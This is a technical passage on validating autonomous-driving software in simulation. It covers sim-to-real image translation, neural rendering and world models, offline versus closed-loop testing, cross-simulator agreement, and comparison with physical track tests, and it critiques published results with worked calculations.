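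Engineers cannot ethically measure how pedestrians react to an oncoming car by driving cars at people, and the dummies used on test tracks move in much simpler ways than people do. A practical alternative is to simulate every close encounter several times, with a pedestrian who keeps walking, one who freezes, one who steps back and one who runs. If the car avoids only the pedestrian who keeps walking, its pass depends on an assumption about how the pedestrian will react. Roadside cameras record near misses, so they could help to show how common each reaction is. But in a near miss somebody reacted in time, so these recordings will contain too few of the reactions that end in a crash.

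## Neural rendering and generated worlds as test environments

A simulator can model tyres and pedestrian movements accurately and still produce a wrong test result, because a camera-based driving network may react differently to rendered images than to real ones. To get images closer to real sensor data, developers can translate the rendered images with a generative network, reconstruct a recorded drive and render it from new positions, or use a network to generate the whole drive.

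### Translating a simulator's pictures

In a closed-loop test, the simulator renders each frame, the translator repaints it in the style of the driving network's training images, and the network steers using the repainted frame. The simulator still provides the lane's position, so the oracle works as before, provided that the translator changes textures and colours without moving the road in the image.

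Amini and Nejati (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images for Testing Autonomous Driving*, compared three translators. CycleGAN trains one network to turn simulated pictures into realistic ones and another to turn them back, and penalises the pair if the round trip doesn't return the original. Neural style transfer adjusts a picture step by step until its textures match those of a chosen photograph. The researchers' own translator, SAEVAE, uses two autoencoders, which are networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it. They trained one of them, V, on the target pictures, so that it reconstructs pictures of that kind well and others badly. They then froze V and trained the other, S, on simulator pictures x to minimise

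loss = |S(x) − x| + α · |V(S(x)) − S(x)|

The part before the plus sign preserves the content of the picture. The part after it is large when V reconstructs the result badly, so it pushes S towards pictures that resemble the target set. α sets the balance between the two parts. Only S runs during a test, and it takes 0.05 seconds per picture, compared with 0.30 for CycleGAN and 4.69 for style transfer.

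Amini and Nejati had four end-to-end steering networks drive 100 random country roads in BeamNG at 30 km/h, with no traffic. They counted how often at least half of the car left its lane.

| Network | No translation | SAEVAE | CycleGAN | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 2.10 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 2.26 |
| Chauffeur | 2.47 | 1.47 | 2.15 | 2.60 |
| Dave2 | 1.74 | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.11 |
| Epoch | 1.91 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.50 |

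SAEVAE reduced the average number of departures per road by between 24% and 40%. Style transfer increased it for three of the four networks. (The study's headline figure, a reduction in failures of "up to 80%", matches a different measure, how close the car stayed to the middle of its lane.)

These results are weaker evidence about real roads than the title suggests. The networks had learned to steer from Udacity's "Jungle" images, which come from another simulator, so the translators were making one simulator look like another. A detector tested on real KITTI photographs had an average precision of only about 0.014, which is too low to support any conclusion about translation.

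Fewer failures are a success only if the failures that disappeared were false alarms. A translator that made faint lane markings clearer would also reduce the count, and would give testers false confidence. Because the target here was itself a simulator, it would have been fairly easy to rebuild the same roads in Udacity's simulator and check whether the networks leave the lane at the same bends.

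### Do image-quality scores predict behaviour?

*Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) examined 13 existing scores that testers might use to judge whether a translated picture is good enough, using matched pairs of real and simulated pictures. For vehicle detection, Lambertenghi and Stocco ran YOLOv3 on KITTI and its virtual copy. For lane keeping, they ran a steering network on pictures from a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track and from the matching simulator. They translated the simulated pictures with CycleGAN and pix2pix, each at three stages of training, and measured how much the network's error on each translated picture differed from its error on the real one.

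A useful score should correlate with that difference. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares two pictures pixel by pixel, did so for lane keeping with CycleGAN. The difference in error tended to be smaller when the pixels were closer, with correlations of −0.33 to −0.45. For vehicle detection with pix2pix, the correlation had the wrong sign (+0.30 to +0.35), meaning that pictures closer to the real ones by this measure tended to give less realistic detections. A likely reason is that most of a street picture is road, sky and trees, so a translator can match those and still smear the car that needs to be detected.

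Scores for whole sets of pictures looked more promising. The best known is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses an image classifier to extract features from two sets and compares the statistics of those features. Its correlation with the difference in error was 0.64 for lane keeping but 0.24 for vehicle detection. With only six translated sets per task, chance could explain much of either correlation.

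Lambertenghi and Stocco then built a task-specific score. They trained a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, and checked only whether the road pixels (for lane keeping) or the vehicle pixels (for detection) were still in the right places after translation. The score's correlation with errors in the driving task always had the expected sign, ranging from 0.31 to 0.44 for lane keeping and from 0.15 to 0.57 for vehicle detection. The score is a sensible way to choose between translators, but even a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation. A good score therefore can't guarantee that the network under test will respond to a particular picture as it would to the real one. The study also used only single pictures, not closed-loop drives.

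### Searching with translated pictures

Translation errors matter more when a test searches for failures, because the search can also pick out failures caused by those errors. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) presents such a search, called DESIGNATE. The AirSim simulator places a car in a virtual town and outputs a label map, which gives the class of every pixel. A generative network trained on Cityscapes, a set of mostly German street photographs, turns the map into a realistic picture. The network under test labels the picture's pixels, and the program compares these labels with the map. An evolutionary search then changes the car's position and direction to find pictures that lower the network's score for labeling cars and differ from those already found.

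The painting network fills in all the details missing from the map, such as the colour of a car or the direction of the light, so testers lose control of some of the settings that Tuncali and colleagues varied on purpose.

On real Cityscapes photographs, the tested network's car pixels had an average IoU of 0.71 with the true ones. Painted pictures from random positions gave a median of 0.85, and the search lowered this to 0.77. In at least a quarter of the pictures the search kept, the network labeled no car pixels correctly. The same search on untranslated AirSim pictures gave a median of 0.84 and far fewer complete misses.

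The image translator may have caused some of those misses. Attaoui and colleagues found that distant cars disappear in translation because the training photographs contain hardly any cars that small. They consider such cars irrelevant to driving, which may be fair in a town. On a motorway, however, a distant car can matter a great deal, because a car travelling at 130 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 80 metres to stop. A separate generator, which adds weather to photographs much as DeepRoad did, produced rainy and snowy daytime scenes with no visible cars. Those scenes had a median score of 0.10, and Attaoui and colleagues rightly call them useless for testing.

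DESIGNATE has a filter meant to remove pictures that no longer match their labels. It runs the network on both the simulator's picture and the painted one, and discards the pair if the painted picture scores worse by more than 0.1, because a network trained on photographs should do better on the more realistic picture. The filter can discard real failures and keep false ones. If the network does poorly on some realistic detail that the simulator lacks, such as reflections on a wet car, the filter throws away evidence of a real weakness. If the network misses a tiny car in the simulator's picture and the painter then erases that car, both scores are zero, so the pair is kept and the painted picture counts as a failure of the network. Looking through a few dozen of the zero-score pictures would show how common this second error is.

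The researchers ran the same comparison on a rough simulator of the surface of Mars, built to test a network for rovers. The search found *lower* scores without translation (a median of 0.32, against 0.49 with it), which the researchers attributed to unrealistic images. Translation can therefore raise or lower the number of failures, and neither change shows that it has made the test more accurate.

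### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Neural rendering starts from a real drive, so nobody has to model the street by hand. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To render one pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera into the scene, queries the network at points along the ray and blends the answers:

pixel colour = sum of Tᵢ · αᵢ · cᵢ over all points i

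Tᵢ = (1 − α₁) · (1 − α₂) · … · (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour at point i, αᵢ is its opacity, which follows from the density, and Tᵢ is the share of light that passes the points in front of it. If a ray crosses mist with an opacity of 0.2 and then meets a red car with an opacity of 0.9, the mist supplies 20% of the pixel's colour, the car supplies 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and whatever lies behind the car supplies the other 8%. Training compares rendered pixels with recorded ones and adjusts the network until they match. Gaussian splatting blends colours in much the same way but stores the scene as many soft, coloured blobs, which a graphics processor can project onto the picture very quickly.

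For a closed-loop test, developers reconstruct the moving vehicles separately from the background so that they can move those vehicles within the scene. The vehicle dynamics model computes where the ego vehicle would be after the latest command, and the renderer produces the image from that position.

In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) measured how well detectors trained on real photographs work on rendered pictures. They used NeuRAD, then a leading method for driving scenes, to reconstruct drives from the nuScenes dataset. They held back some recorded frames from the reconstruction and rendered the scene from the same positions, so every rendered picture had a real counterpart. This is easy for a renderer because each position lies between two recorded ones. They also left out night scenes and heavy rain, since no renderer at the time could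 handle lens flare or spray.

The table gives each detector's mean average precision in percent, before and after further training on NeRF-like pictures.

| Detector | Real, before | Rendered, before | Real, after | Rendered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 32.5 | 24.5 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 31.4 | 26.1 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 37.5 | 33.0 |

Before the extra training, FCOS3D lost 58% of its score on rendered pictures, while BEVFormer lost only 24% on the same pictures. How realistic a renderer is therefore depends on the detector, so testers have to measure it with the detector that will be in the car.

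Lindström and colleagues also calculated detection agreement. They scored the detections on the rendered picture using those on the real picture as the correct answer, then swapped the two and averaged the scores. This is more useful to a tester than comparing precision, because a detector could score equally well on both pictures while missing different cars. Agreement was 77% for BEVFormer and 46% for FCOS3D.

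The disagreements may matter more in closed loop than one would expect from these percentages. If the renderer reconstructs a parked van badly, the van will probably look wrong throughout the ego vehicle's approach. The detector could then miss it long enough to cause a crash that would not happen on the real street.

### Training the detector to accept rendered pictures

Lindström and colleagues made the detectors more tolerant of the renderer's flaws instead of improving the renderer. For the "after" columns, they trained an image-to-image network to add typical NeRF flaws to real photographs, then continued training the detectors with the altered photographs mixed in. FCOS3D gained 11 points on rendered pictures and lost nothing on real ones. PETR gained 6 points on rendered pictures but lost 7 on real ones, almost a fifth of its score. The researchers say the method lowers performance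 on real data little or not at all, but that doesn't fit PETR's result.

The test is fair only if the car runs the same retrained detector as the simulator. Otherwise, the tester has examined a different network from the one in the car. But by putting the retrained detector in the car, developers may make it slightly worse on real roads in order to make it easier to test. That trade-off seems worthwhile for FCOS3D but not for PETR, so developers need to check the real-world scores each time they retrain a detector.

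### Leaving the recorded path

A closed-loop test soon needs images from positions the recording car never occupied. A car that is one degree off course at 50 km/h is a metre from the recorded path after about four seconds. From there, its camera should see a little more of what is behind the parked cars, but the recording may not include that area.

Lindström and colleagues rendered views from one and two metres to either side and ran the retrained detectors on them. BEVFormer's agreement with its detections on the real pictures fell from 77% with no shift to 68% at one metre and 60% at two, and FCOS3D's fell from 62% to 43% and 40%. No real pictures exist from the shifted positions, so we cannot tell how much of the loss comes from bad rendering and how much from the change of view, which might hide a car or make it harder to recognise.

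In one of their examples, the researchers tested MapTRv2, a network that draws lane and road boundaries from camera pictures. When they moved the camera two metres to the left, the car should have been straddling the edge of the road, but MapTRv2 still placed it inside. Software that steers by this map would not correct its course. Part of the problem was that the network had too little training on unusual camera positions. When Lindström and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on rendered views from rotated cameras, its score on views at a right angle to the original rose from 5.2 to 17.3, and its score on real pictures rose from 26.6 to 27.5. A tester who dismissed the mistake as a rendering error would have missed this weakness in the network.

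FID and a similar measure, LPIPS, were the image scores that best tracked detection agreement for BEVFormer. FID needs no real picture from the same position, so a tester could use it to decide how far a simulated car may stray from the recorded path before the results become unusable. This looks practical, but FID performed weakly for YOLOv3 in Lambertenghi and Stocco's experiment, so the tester should first confirm that it works for the detector in question.

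### Generating the drive

These measurements date from 2024, and newer renderers may do better. The restriction to places near the recording remains, according to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which presents a world model as the alternative. A world model is a generative network that produces future sensor data in response to driving actions. NVIDIA's loop works like this:

1. The driving network, Alpamayo 1, sends an action to AlpaSim, NVIDIA's program for running closed-loop tests.
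2. AlpaSim updates the state of the scene, including the position of the ego vehicle.
3. The system draws this state as a plain diagram for each camera, with lines for lanes and crosswalks and boxes for road users.
4. OmniDreams paints camera frames over the diagram. A text prompt sets the weather and the light, and a memory of earlier frames keeps the street looking the same from one moment to the next.
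5. The driving network receives the frames and chooses its next action.

NVIDIA built OmniDreams on its general video model, Cosmos, and trained it further on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. The single-camera version produces 68 frames per second on one graphics processor, which is fast enough to run in real time.

This division of labour helps because the video network doesn't have to predict how far the car moves when it brakes. But the paths of other road users also come from outside the network. If they come from a recording, the replay problems described earlier remain, even if OmniDreams makes pedestrians' leg movements look realistic.

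OmniDreams generates frames in blocks of 8 with one camera and 16 with four, so a brake command that arrives during a block can't change the pictures until the next one. If each frame covers a thirtieth of a second, as in the training videos, a block lasts 0.27 or 0.53 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 3.7 or 7.4 metres in that time. In the emergency stop described earlier, a delay of 0.2 seconds was enough to cause an impact.

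Waymo (2026) announced a world model in February, built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model generates both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control it through driving actions, the layout of the road and other road users, or written descriptions. They can simulate what would have happened if the car had driven on instead of yielding, or generate scenes that the fleet has never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant.

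Waymo claims that the model stays realistic on routes far from the recorded one, where Gaussian splatting breaks down. The announcement includes example videos but no benchmark figures or independent evaluation, so outsiders can judge how the scenes look but not whether Waymo's driving system behaves in them as it would on a street. The company's crash record doesn't show whether the simulator is accurate either. Wayve, a self-driving company in London, has also developed driving world models, called GAIA.

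Waymo can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with both camera and lidar data, and describes this as its most realistic and factual kind of scene. The lidar data deserves particular caution because a dashcam records no laser distances, so the model has to infer every one.

### Checking that the generated world follows the controls

Testers can examine a world model before they connect a driving system to it, starting with simple geometry. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at a steady 50 km/h and a parked car is 40 metres ahead. After 1.44 seconds the distance has halved, so the parked car should be twice as tall in the picture. If this takes 1.6 seconds in the generated video, the scene is approaching at 45 km/h, and the driving system has 11% more time to react than it would on a real street.

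Objects also have to persist while hidden. A pedestrian who walks behind a van at 1.4 m/s and stays hidden for two seconds should reappear 2.8 metres further on, in the same coat. If a child walked behind a van and never reappeared, the car would not have to avoid the child, and the test would be much too easy.

In a system like NVIDIA's, the generated pictures must also match the boxes. If the oracle checks for collisions with the boxes while the driving network receives only the pictures, any mismatch can change the test verdict. If OmniDreams leaves out a pedestrian who has a box, the car may drive through the box, and the oracle then reports a false collision. The car can also run over a pedestrian whom OmniDreams draws without a box and still pass the test. A tester can look for mismatches by running a separate detector on the pictures, comparing its output with the boxes, and inspecting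 the disagreements by eye.

These checks should concentrate on hard braking and swerving, because these manoeuvres decide the outcome of most safety tests and a world model is probably least reliable at simulating them. The actions in NVIDIA's training data came from test drivers, who presumably spent very little time skidding or drifting towards a kerb.

Another risk arises when the driving network and the world model are built on the same video model. NVIDIA's researchers turned OmniDreams into a driving network, which in preliminary results collided in 4.2% of cases on one of the company's datasets, compared with 6.9% for the much larger Alpamayo 1.5. It would be unwise to test such a network only in worlds that OmniDreams generates. If the underlying video model was trained on very little footage of people lying in the road, the driving network may fail to recognise them and the simulator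 may fail to render them properly, so the weakness might never show up in testing.

### Are realistic pictures enough?

Generated pictures are usually called "indistinguishable" from real ones when people can't tell them apart, but people are poor judges of what affects a network. Amini and Nejati remark that SAEVAE's changes may not be obvious to the human eye, yet those changes cut one network's lane departures by 40%. This weakens the argument behind all these methods, which is that a test with indistinguishable pictures is valid because the driving system will treat them like real ones. The argument would hold if the pictures were identical.

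A better test is to generate a copy of a real drive, run the same driving software on both and compare how it behaves. If the software starts to brake 30 metres before a real pedestrian, a copy in which it starts to brake at 29 metres is good enough for many purposes, but one in which it starts at 20 metres is not, however realistic it looks. The comparison should include bad weather and unusual scenes, for which some real footage exists. NVIDIA's researchers, for example, set aside 5,000 real clips that include snow, fog, construction zones and accident scenes.

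Testers can't make this comparison for the elephant unless a car with the same sensors has encountered one. They could instead check large animals that are easier to find, such as cows and horses. If the driving system reacts similarly to real and generated cattle, its reaction to a generated elephant becomes more believable, though the elephant's lidar data would still be a guess. A crash in the elephant scene is worth investigating because it may reveal that the software ignores large objects it can't classify, but a pass is much weaker evidence of how the software would handle a real elephant.

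Generated weather raises a different problem because it changes the images without changing the friction in the vehicle dynamics model. If a tester uses a world model to generate a snow-covered street but leaves the friction coefficient at 0.8, the simulated car will still stop from 50 km/h in 12.3 metres. On packed snow, with a coefficient of perhaps 0.25, it would need about 39 metres.

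## Comparing test methods and simulators with one another

A tester cannot tell from a single result whether the simulated road had the wrong friction. One easy check is to test the same driving network with a second method or simulator and see whether the results agree.

### The same network offline and in closed loop

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three steering networks from Udacity's competition both offline and in closed loop. They generated 90 scenarios in PreScan with different roads, weather and surroundings. In the offline tests, each network predicted steering angles for a sequence of images and passed if its average error against the simulator's angles was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop tests, the network steered the car and passed if it stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

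| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed closed loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 152 of the 270 cases, and in 150 of those the network passed offline and failed in closed loop. An offline failure was therefore a reliable warning of failure in closed loop, but an offline pass was very weak evidence that the network would pass there too. Autumn failed 84% of all its closed-loop tests, and 75% of those where it had passed offline. The conference version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), used 50 scenarios and two of the networks. The tests disagreed less often in that version (44% for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur), and in every disagreement the network passed offline and failed in closed loop.

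The high failure rates probably reflect PreScan as well as the networks, which had learned to steer from real photographs. Chauffeur made larger errors on PreScan's images than on comparable real ones, so some of its closed-loop failures may be false alarms. The comparison between the two tests is still fair, because both used PreScan's images.

The limit of 2.5 degrees looks too lenient, though. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it as the error that would take a car one metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct if the car's *heading* is 2.5 degrees off, since it covers 22.5 metres in that time, but a car whose front wheels point 2.5 degrees too far to the right keeps turning. By the kinematic bicycle model, with axles 2.7 metres apart, it would end up about four metres off course, and an error of 0.6 degrees would be enough to move it one metre. A stricter limit would have removed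 some of the disagreements, but the offline error would still have been an imperfect guide to how far the car strays. Its rank correlation with the car's largest distance from the lane's centre was below 0.5 for all three networks, and that figure does not depend on any limit.

Each simulation took up to 20 or 30 minutes, so the researchers also looked for scenarios in which a developer could skip the simulation and rely on the offline result. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they found no rule that predicted with more than 71% accuracy when the two results would agree.

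### How errors add up or cancel out

As described earlier, a network that always steers one degree too far to the right can have a small offline error and still leave its lane. A network that alternates between one degree too far right and one degree too far left from frame to frame gets the same offline score, but its car goes almost straight.

A large error in a single frame may do little harm. At 30 km/h and 20 frames per second, a steering error of 10 degrees lasting one frame turns the car by about 1.6 degrees. The car then drifts 23 centimetres over the next second, and a competent network will steer back. In one of Ul Haq and colleagues' scenarios, by contrast, the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane even though the error was below one degree in every image.

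Testers can account for some of this offline by converting a sequence of steering and pedal commands into a path and measuring the path's error. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) did this with simple vehicle models, and the path errors matched closed-loop success better than the errors in individual commands did. However, a computed path doesn't show how the network would respond to images from an unfamiliar position.

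### A replication with a better result

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the 2020 study and judged offline tests much more favourably. They had two main objections to the original design. First, it averaged the error over a whole drive, which mixes the few seconds before a failure with a long stretch of good driving. Second, it used the steering angles of PreScan's autopilot as the reference. Because that autopilot stays in its lane, its angles are the wrong reference for a network that is already drifting out of the lane.

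The researchers used Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car that drives itself round an 11-metre indoor track, and its matching simulator. They caused failures by corrupting the camera images with noise, blur or artificial fog. For each failure, they measured the steering error only over the last three seconds before the car left the road. They defined the correct angle for each image as the human driver's angle in the most similar-looking training image from the same part of the track. They tried the original whole-drive method in the simulator for comparison.

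| Test | Network | Failures also detected offline | Normal driving wrongly failed offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, whole drive | Autumn | 7 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Simulator, whole drive | Chauffeur | 9 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Simulator, last 3 seconds | Autumn | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Simulator, last 3 seconds | Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Model car, last 3 seconds | Autumn | 16 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
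| Model car, last 3 seconds | Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

(One row of the paper's own table gives 16 for Chauffeur on the model car, but its column totals and text give 18.)

In the examples that Stocco and colleagues examined, the wrongly failed cases on the model car came from harmless differences between the network's steering and the human's. The network sometimes began a turn a few frames before the human had, or kept straight where the human was correcting an earlier mistake, but the car stayed on the track.

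The replication shows that a steering network usually makes measurable errors just before it fails. It does not show that an offline test could have predicted the failure, because a tester can identify the last three seconds before a failure only after the car has left the road in a closed-loop test. The images from those seconds also exist only because the network drove the car there. The failures may have been easier to detect than those in the original study, since a badly corrupted image tends to cause a large error at once. The normal driving for each network came from a single lap.

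The method is very useful for diagnosing simulated crashes because a developer can use it to see whether the steering was wrong in the final seconds or the problem began earlier.

### Offline scores for newer networks

Current end-to-end networks usually plan a path for the next few seconds, and the oldest way to score them offline is to measure how far this path is from the one a human took. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) compared 83 planners in the nuPlan simulator and found almost no correlation between this distance and the planners' closed-loop scores. For example, a planner that passes a parked van when the human waited behind it gets a bad offline score, though both choices may be safe.

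NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, instead computes what would happen if the car followed the planned path for four seconds. Its original score is

score = N · D · (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

N falls to zero if the car causes a collision, and D falls to zero if it leaves the drivable area. T measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, P measures progress along the route, and C measures comfort. A later variant of this score had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop results for the 83 planners.

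Cao and colleagues raised this to 0.89 by adding a second stage. Before any test, they render camera images from up to about 20 positions around the place where the human driver was after four seconds. The network under test plans a path from the original images, then plans again from each prepared position. A position x counts with the weight

w = exp( −|x − e|² / 2σ² )

where e is the end of the network's first path. With their setting of σ² = 0.1, a position half a metre from e counts 29% as much as one exactly at e, and a position a metre away counts less than 1%. The test therefore checks whether the network can recover from the sort of drift that it would cause itself, and it needs only a sixth as many interactions as a closed-loop simulation. But the planners in the correlation experiment received the exact positions of all objects instead of camera images, so the 0.89 is not evidence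 that the rendered images are good enough.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for eight end-to-end networks on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks' scores was 0.90. The collision part of the NAVSIM score alone had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the Bench2Drive score, partly because all eight networks scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that part.

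SafeDrive, the network with the best collision score, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation doesn't fit their data very well, because the version of Bench2Drive they used here reports slow driving separately. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the networks that passed it in the closed-loop ranking. Chance may explain part of the drop, since the same network's Bench2Drive score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

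The closed-loop score also measures more than safety. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5, so a car that hits one and then finishes its route with no other violations still gets half the points.

It also matters which networks a study compares. In a Waymo study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), training one family of networks with more computing power reduced both offline error and the number of closed-loop failures. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of a single network and found that versions with better offline collision scores tended to do worse in closed loop, possibly because the recorded traffic could not react. Of the five networks in *DriveE2E* (2025), the same one was worst in both tests, but VAD was best offline and UniAD was best in closed loop. Offline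 scores seem good enough to reject a bad network early, but a developer choosing between two good ones needs closed-loop tests.

### Giving a planner realistic mistakes

A modular driving system allows a compromise between the two kinds of test. A perception error model imitates the mistakes of the sensors and detector, so that testers can run the planner in closed loop without rendering any images. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

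1. Run the real perception software on recorded drives whose objects people have already labelled.
2. Compare its output with the labels, and fit a statistical model to the errors, such as missed objects and wrong positions.
3. In the simulator, take the true list of objects at each time step and apply errors drawn from the model.
4. Give the altered list to the planner, which brakes or steers, and continue with the next step.

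They fitted such models to Apollo's perception software, using nuScenes recordings. They then compared a camera, a lidar and the two combined in three simulated urban scenarios.

The method is attractive because a detector's average precision is a poor measure of crash risk. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that such scores don't account for how long an error lasts, whether the object matters to the car's path or how the planner reacts. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the pedestrian in ten given consecutive frames is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If each miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, and the overall miss rate is still 20%, the chance is 0.2 × 0.9⁹, or nearly 8%. As with adaptive stress testing, the results therefore depend on whether the error model includes persistent misses.

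After a crash, the tester can also repeat the run without the inserted errors, which amounts to the same check as giving the Sim-ATAV car the pedestrian's true position.

Some researchers argue, correctly in principle, that realistic images are unnecessary as long as the planner receives errors with the right distribution, but that distribution is hard to get. If the error model makes missed detections depend only on distance, a sitting child will be detected as often as a standing adult at the same distance. The model will also leave out errors that never occurred in the recordings. The method requires a list of objects, so it can't replace images in a test of an end-to-end network.

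A less demanding option is to keep the offline test and give more weight to dangerous errors. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates each error by how much effort the car would need to avoid a collision. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a different detector score and checks it against collision rates in closed-loop simulation. Such scores help compare detectors, but Piazzoni and colleagues object that no score can suit every planner, because one planner may handle an error that makes another crash.

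### The same scenario in two simulators

Two closed-loop simulators can also give different results for the same driving system. In 2021, Markus Borg and colleagues tested a pedestrian detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene very simple and ran the same evolutionary search in both simulators, finding dangerous scenarios in each. But when they ran identical scenarios in both, the safety violations and the movements of the car and the pedestrian differed.

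A difference like this does not show which simulator is wrong, but a tester can narrow down the cause by comparing when the detector first found the pedestrian in each run, when the car began to brake and how far it travelled while braking. If only the braking distance differs, the cause is probably the vehicle dynamics model, and a braking test with a real car could show which simulator is wrong.

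Matteo Biagiola and colleagues proposed combining simulators, which they call "digital siblings". They tested a lane-keeping network in BeamNG and in Udacity's simulator and reported a failure only if both simulators predicted one. The pair predicted failures better than either simulator alone. However, they checked the predictions against Donkey Car's own simulator, so the experiment shows only that two simulators can predict failures in a third.

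Counting a failure only when it occurs in both simulators reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. Suppose each simulator detects 80% of real failures and wrongly fails 20% of safe scenarios, and their errors are independent. If both must fail, the combined test detects 64% of real failures and wrongly fails 4% of safe scenarios. If a failure in either simulator counts, it detects 96% of real failures and wrongly fails 36% of safe scenarios. A developer with little time to investigate failures may prefer the first rule. The second seems better for deciding whether a car is safe, because it reduces false confidence.

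MultiSim searches for failures by running each candidate scenario in several simulators and prioritizing scenarios that cause failures in all of them. It finds more shared failures than a search in one simulator does. This helps avoid spending time on failures caused by one simulator's quirks, but it also gives low priority to real failures that only one simulator models well, such as a skid on a wet bend.

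### Repeating a test in one simulator

Before comparing two simulators, a tester should find out how much each one's results vary when the same test is repeated. Amini and colleagues studied this in open-source simulators and found that flaky tests, whose results change from run to run, are common. They also trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run, to reduce the need for repeated runs.

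Flaky tests can make identical simulators appear to differ. If a scenario ends in a collision in 30% of runs, two runs in the same simulator will have different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Comparing the share of collisions over 20 runs in each simulator avoids this mistake.

A scenario must be run more times when collisions are rare. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision, a tester needs 9 runs if the collision rate is 30%, but 59 runs if it is 5%. At 25 minutes each, which is typical of the PreScan simulations described above, 59 runs of one scenario take about 25 hours.

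Randomness affects guided searches more than ordinary test runs, because a search keeps the scenarios with the worst scores. Some of those scenarios are dangerous, and others just had an unlucky run. Testers should therefore repeat the scenarios that a search returns before reporting them. The opposite error is harder to correct, since the search may discard a dangerous scenario after one lucky run and never return to it.

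Variation between runs of the same test is sometimes worth keeping because it can reveal a real weakness in the car. If the simulator drops an image because the computer is busy, the resulting collision may not be evidence of a fault in the car. But the moment when a real pedestrian steps out also varies. If tiny changes in timing decide whether the car stops, it has almost no safety margin, and a tester who fixes the random seed and gets twenty passes will have hidden that.

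### What agreement shows

Two simulators that agree may both be wrong for the same reason. Both may assume a friction coefficient of 0.8 on a wet road, brakes that respond without delay, or pedestrians who never hesitate. They may also share software. Donkey Car's simulator and Udacity's, for example, both use the Unity game engine.

Suppose each simulator misses 10% of real failures. If their errors are independent, two simulators together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. But if half of each simulator's misses come from an assumption that all of them share, two together miss slightly more than 5%, and adding more can't bring the rate below 5%. Nothing in the simulators' results would reveal these shared misses.

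Agreement with a road test is much stronger evidence than agreement between simulators, because the friction of a real road doesn't depend on what the developers assumed. Using some of the few available physical tests on scenarios where the simulators disagree helps to find out which simulator is wrong. Others should go to randomly chosen scenarios that the car passed in every simulator, because a physical test can uncover a failure that all the simulators missed only in those scenarios.

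## Repeating simulated tests with physical vehicles

To find out how often a simulator gives the wrong verdict, a tester runs the same driving software through the same scenario in simulation and with a physical vehicle, and applies the same oracle to both runs. Each scenario gives a pair of verdicts, and the pairs fit into a two-by-two table.

### Two ways to disagree

Suppose a developer runs 200 scenarios in a simulator and repeats all of them on a test track. The numbers here are invented.

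| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Passes in simulation | 10 | 160 | 170 |

The false alarm rate is the share of tests failed in simulation that the vehicle passes on the track, here 12/30, or 40%. The false confidence rate is the share of tests passed in simulation that the vehicle fails on the track, here 10/170, or about 6%.

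The 6% is more worrying. The car failed 28 scenarios on the track, but it had passed 10 of those, more than a third, in simulation. Simulated passes usually far outnumber simulated failures, so even a low false confidence rate can leave many real failures undetected.

The simulator and track results match in 178 of the 200 scenarios, or 89%. That is only slightly more than the 172 matches, or 86%, that a simulator would get by returning a pass every time.

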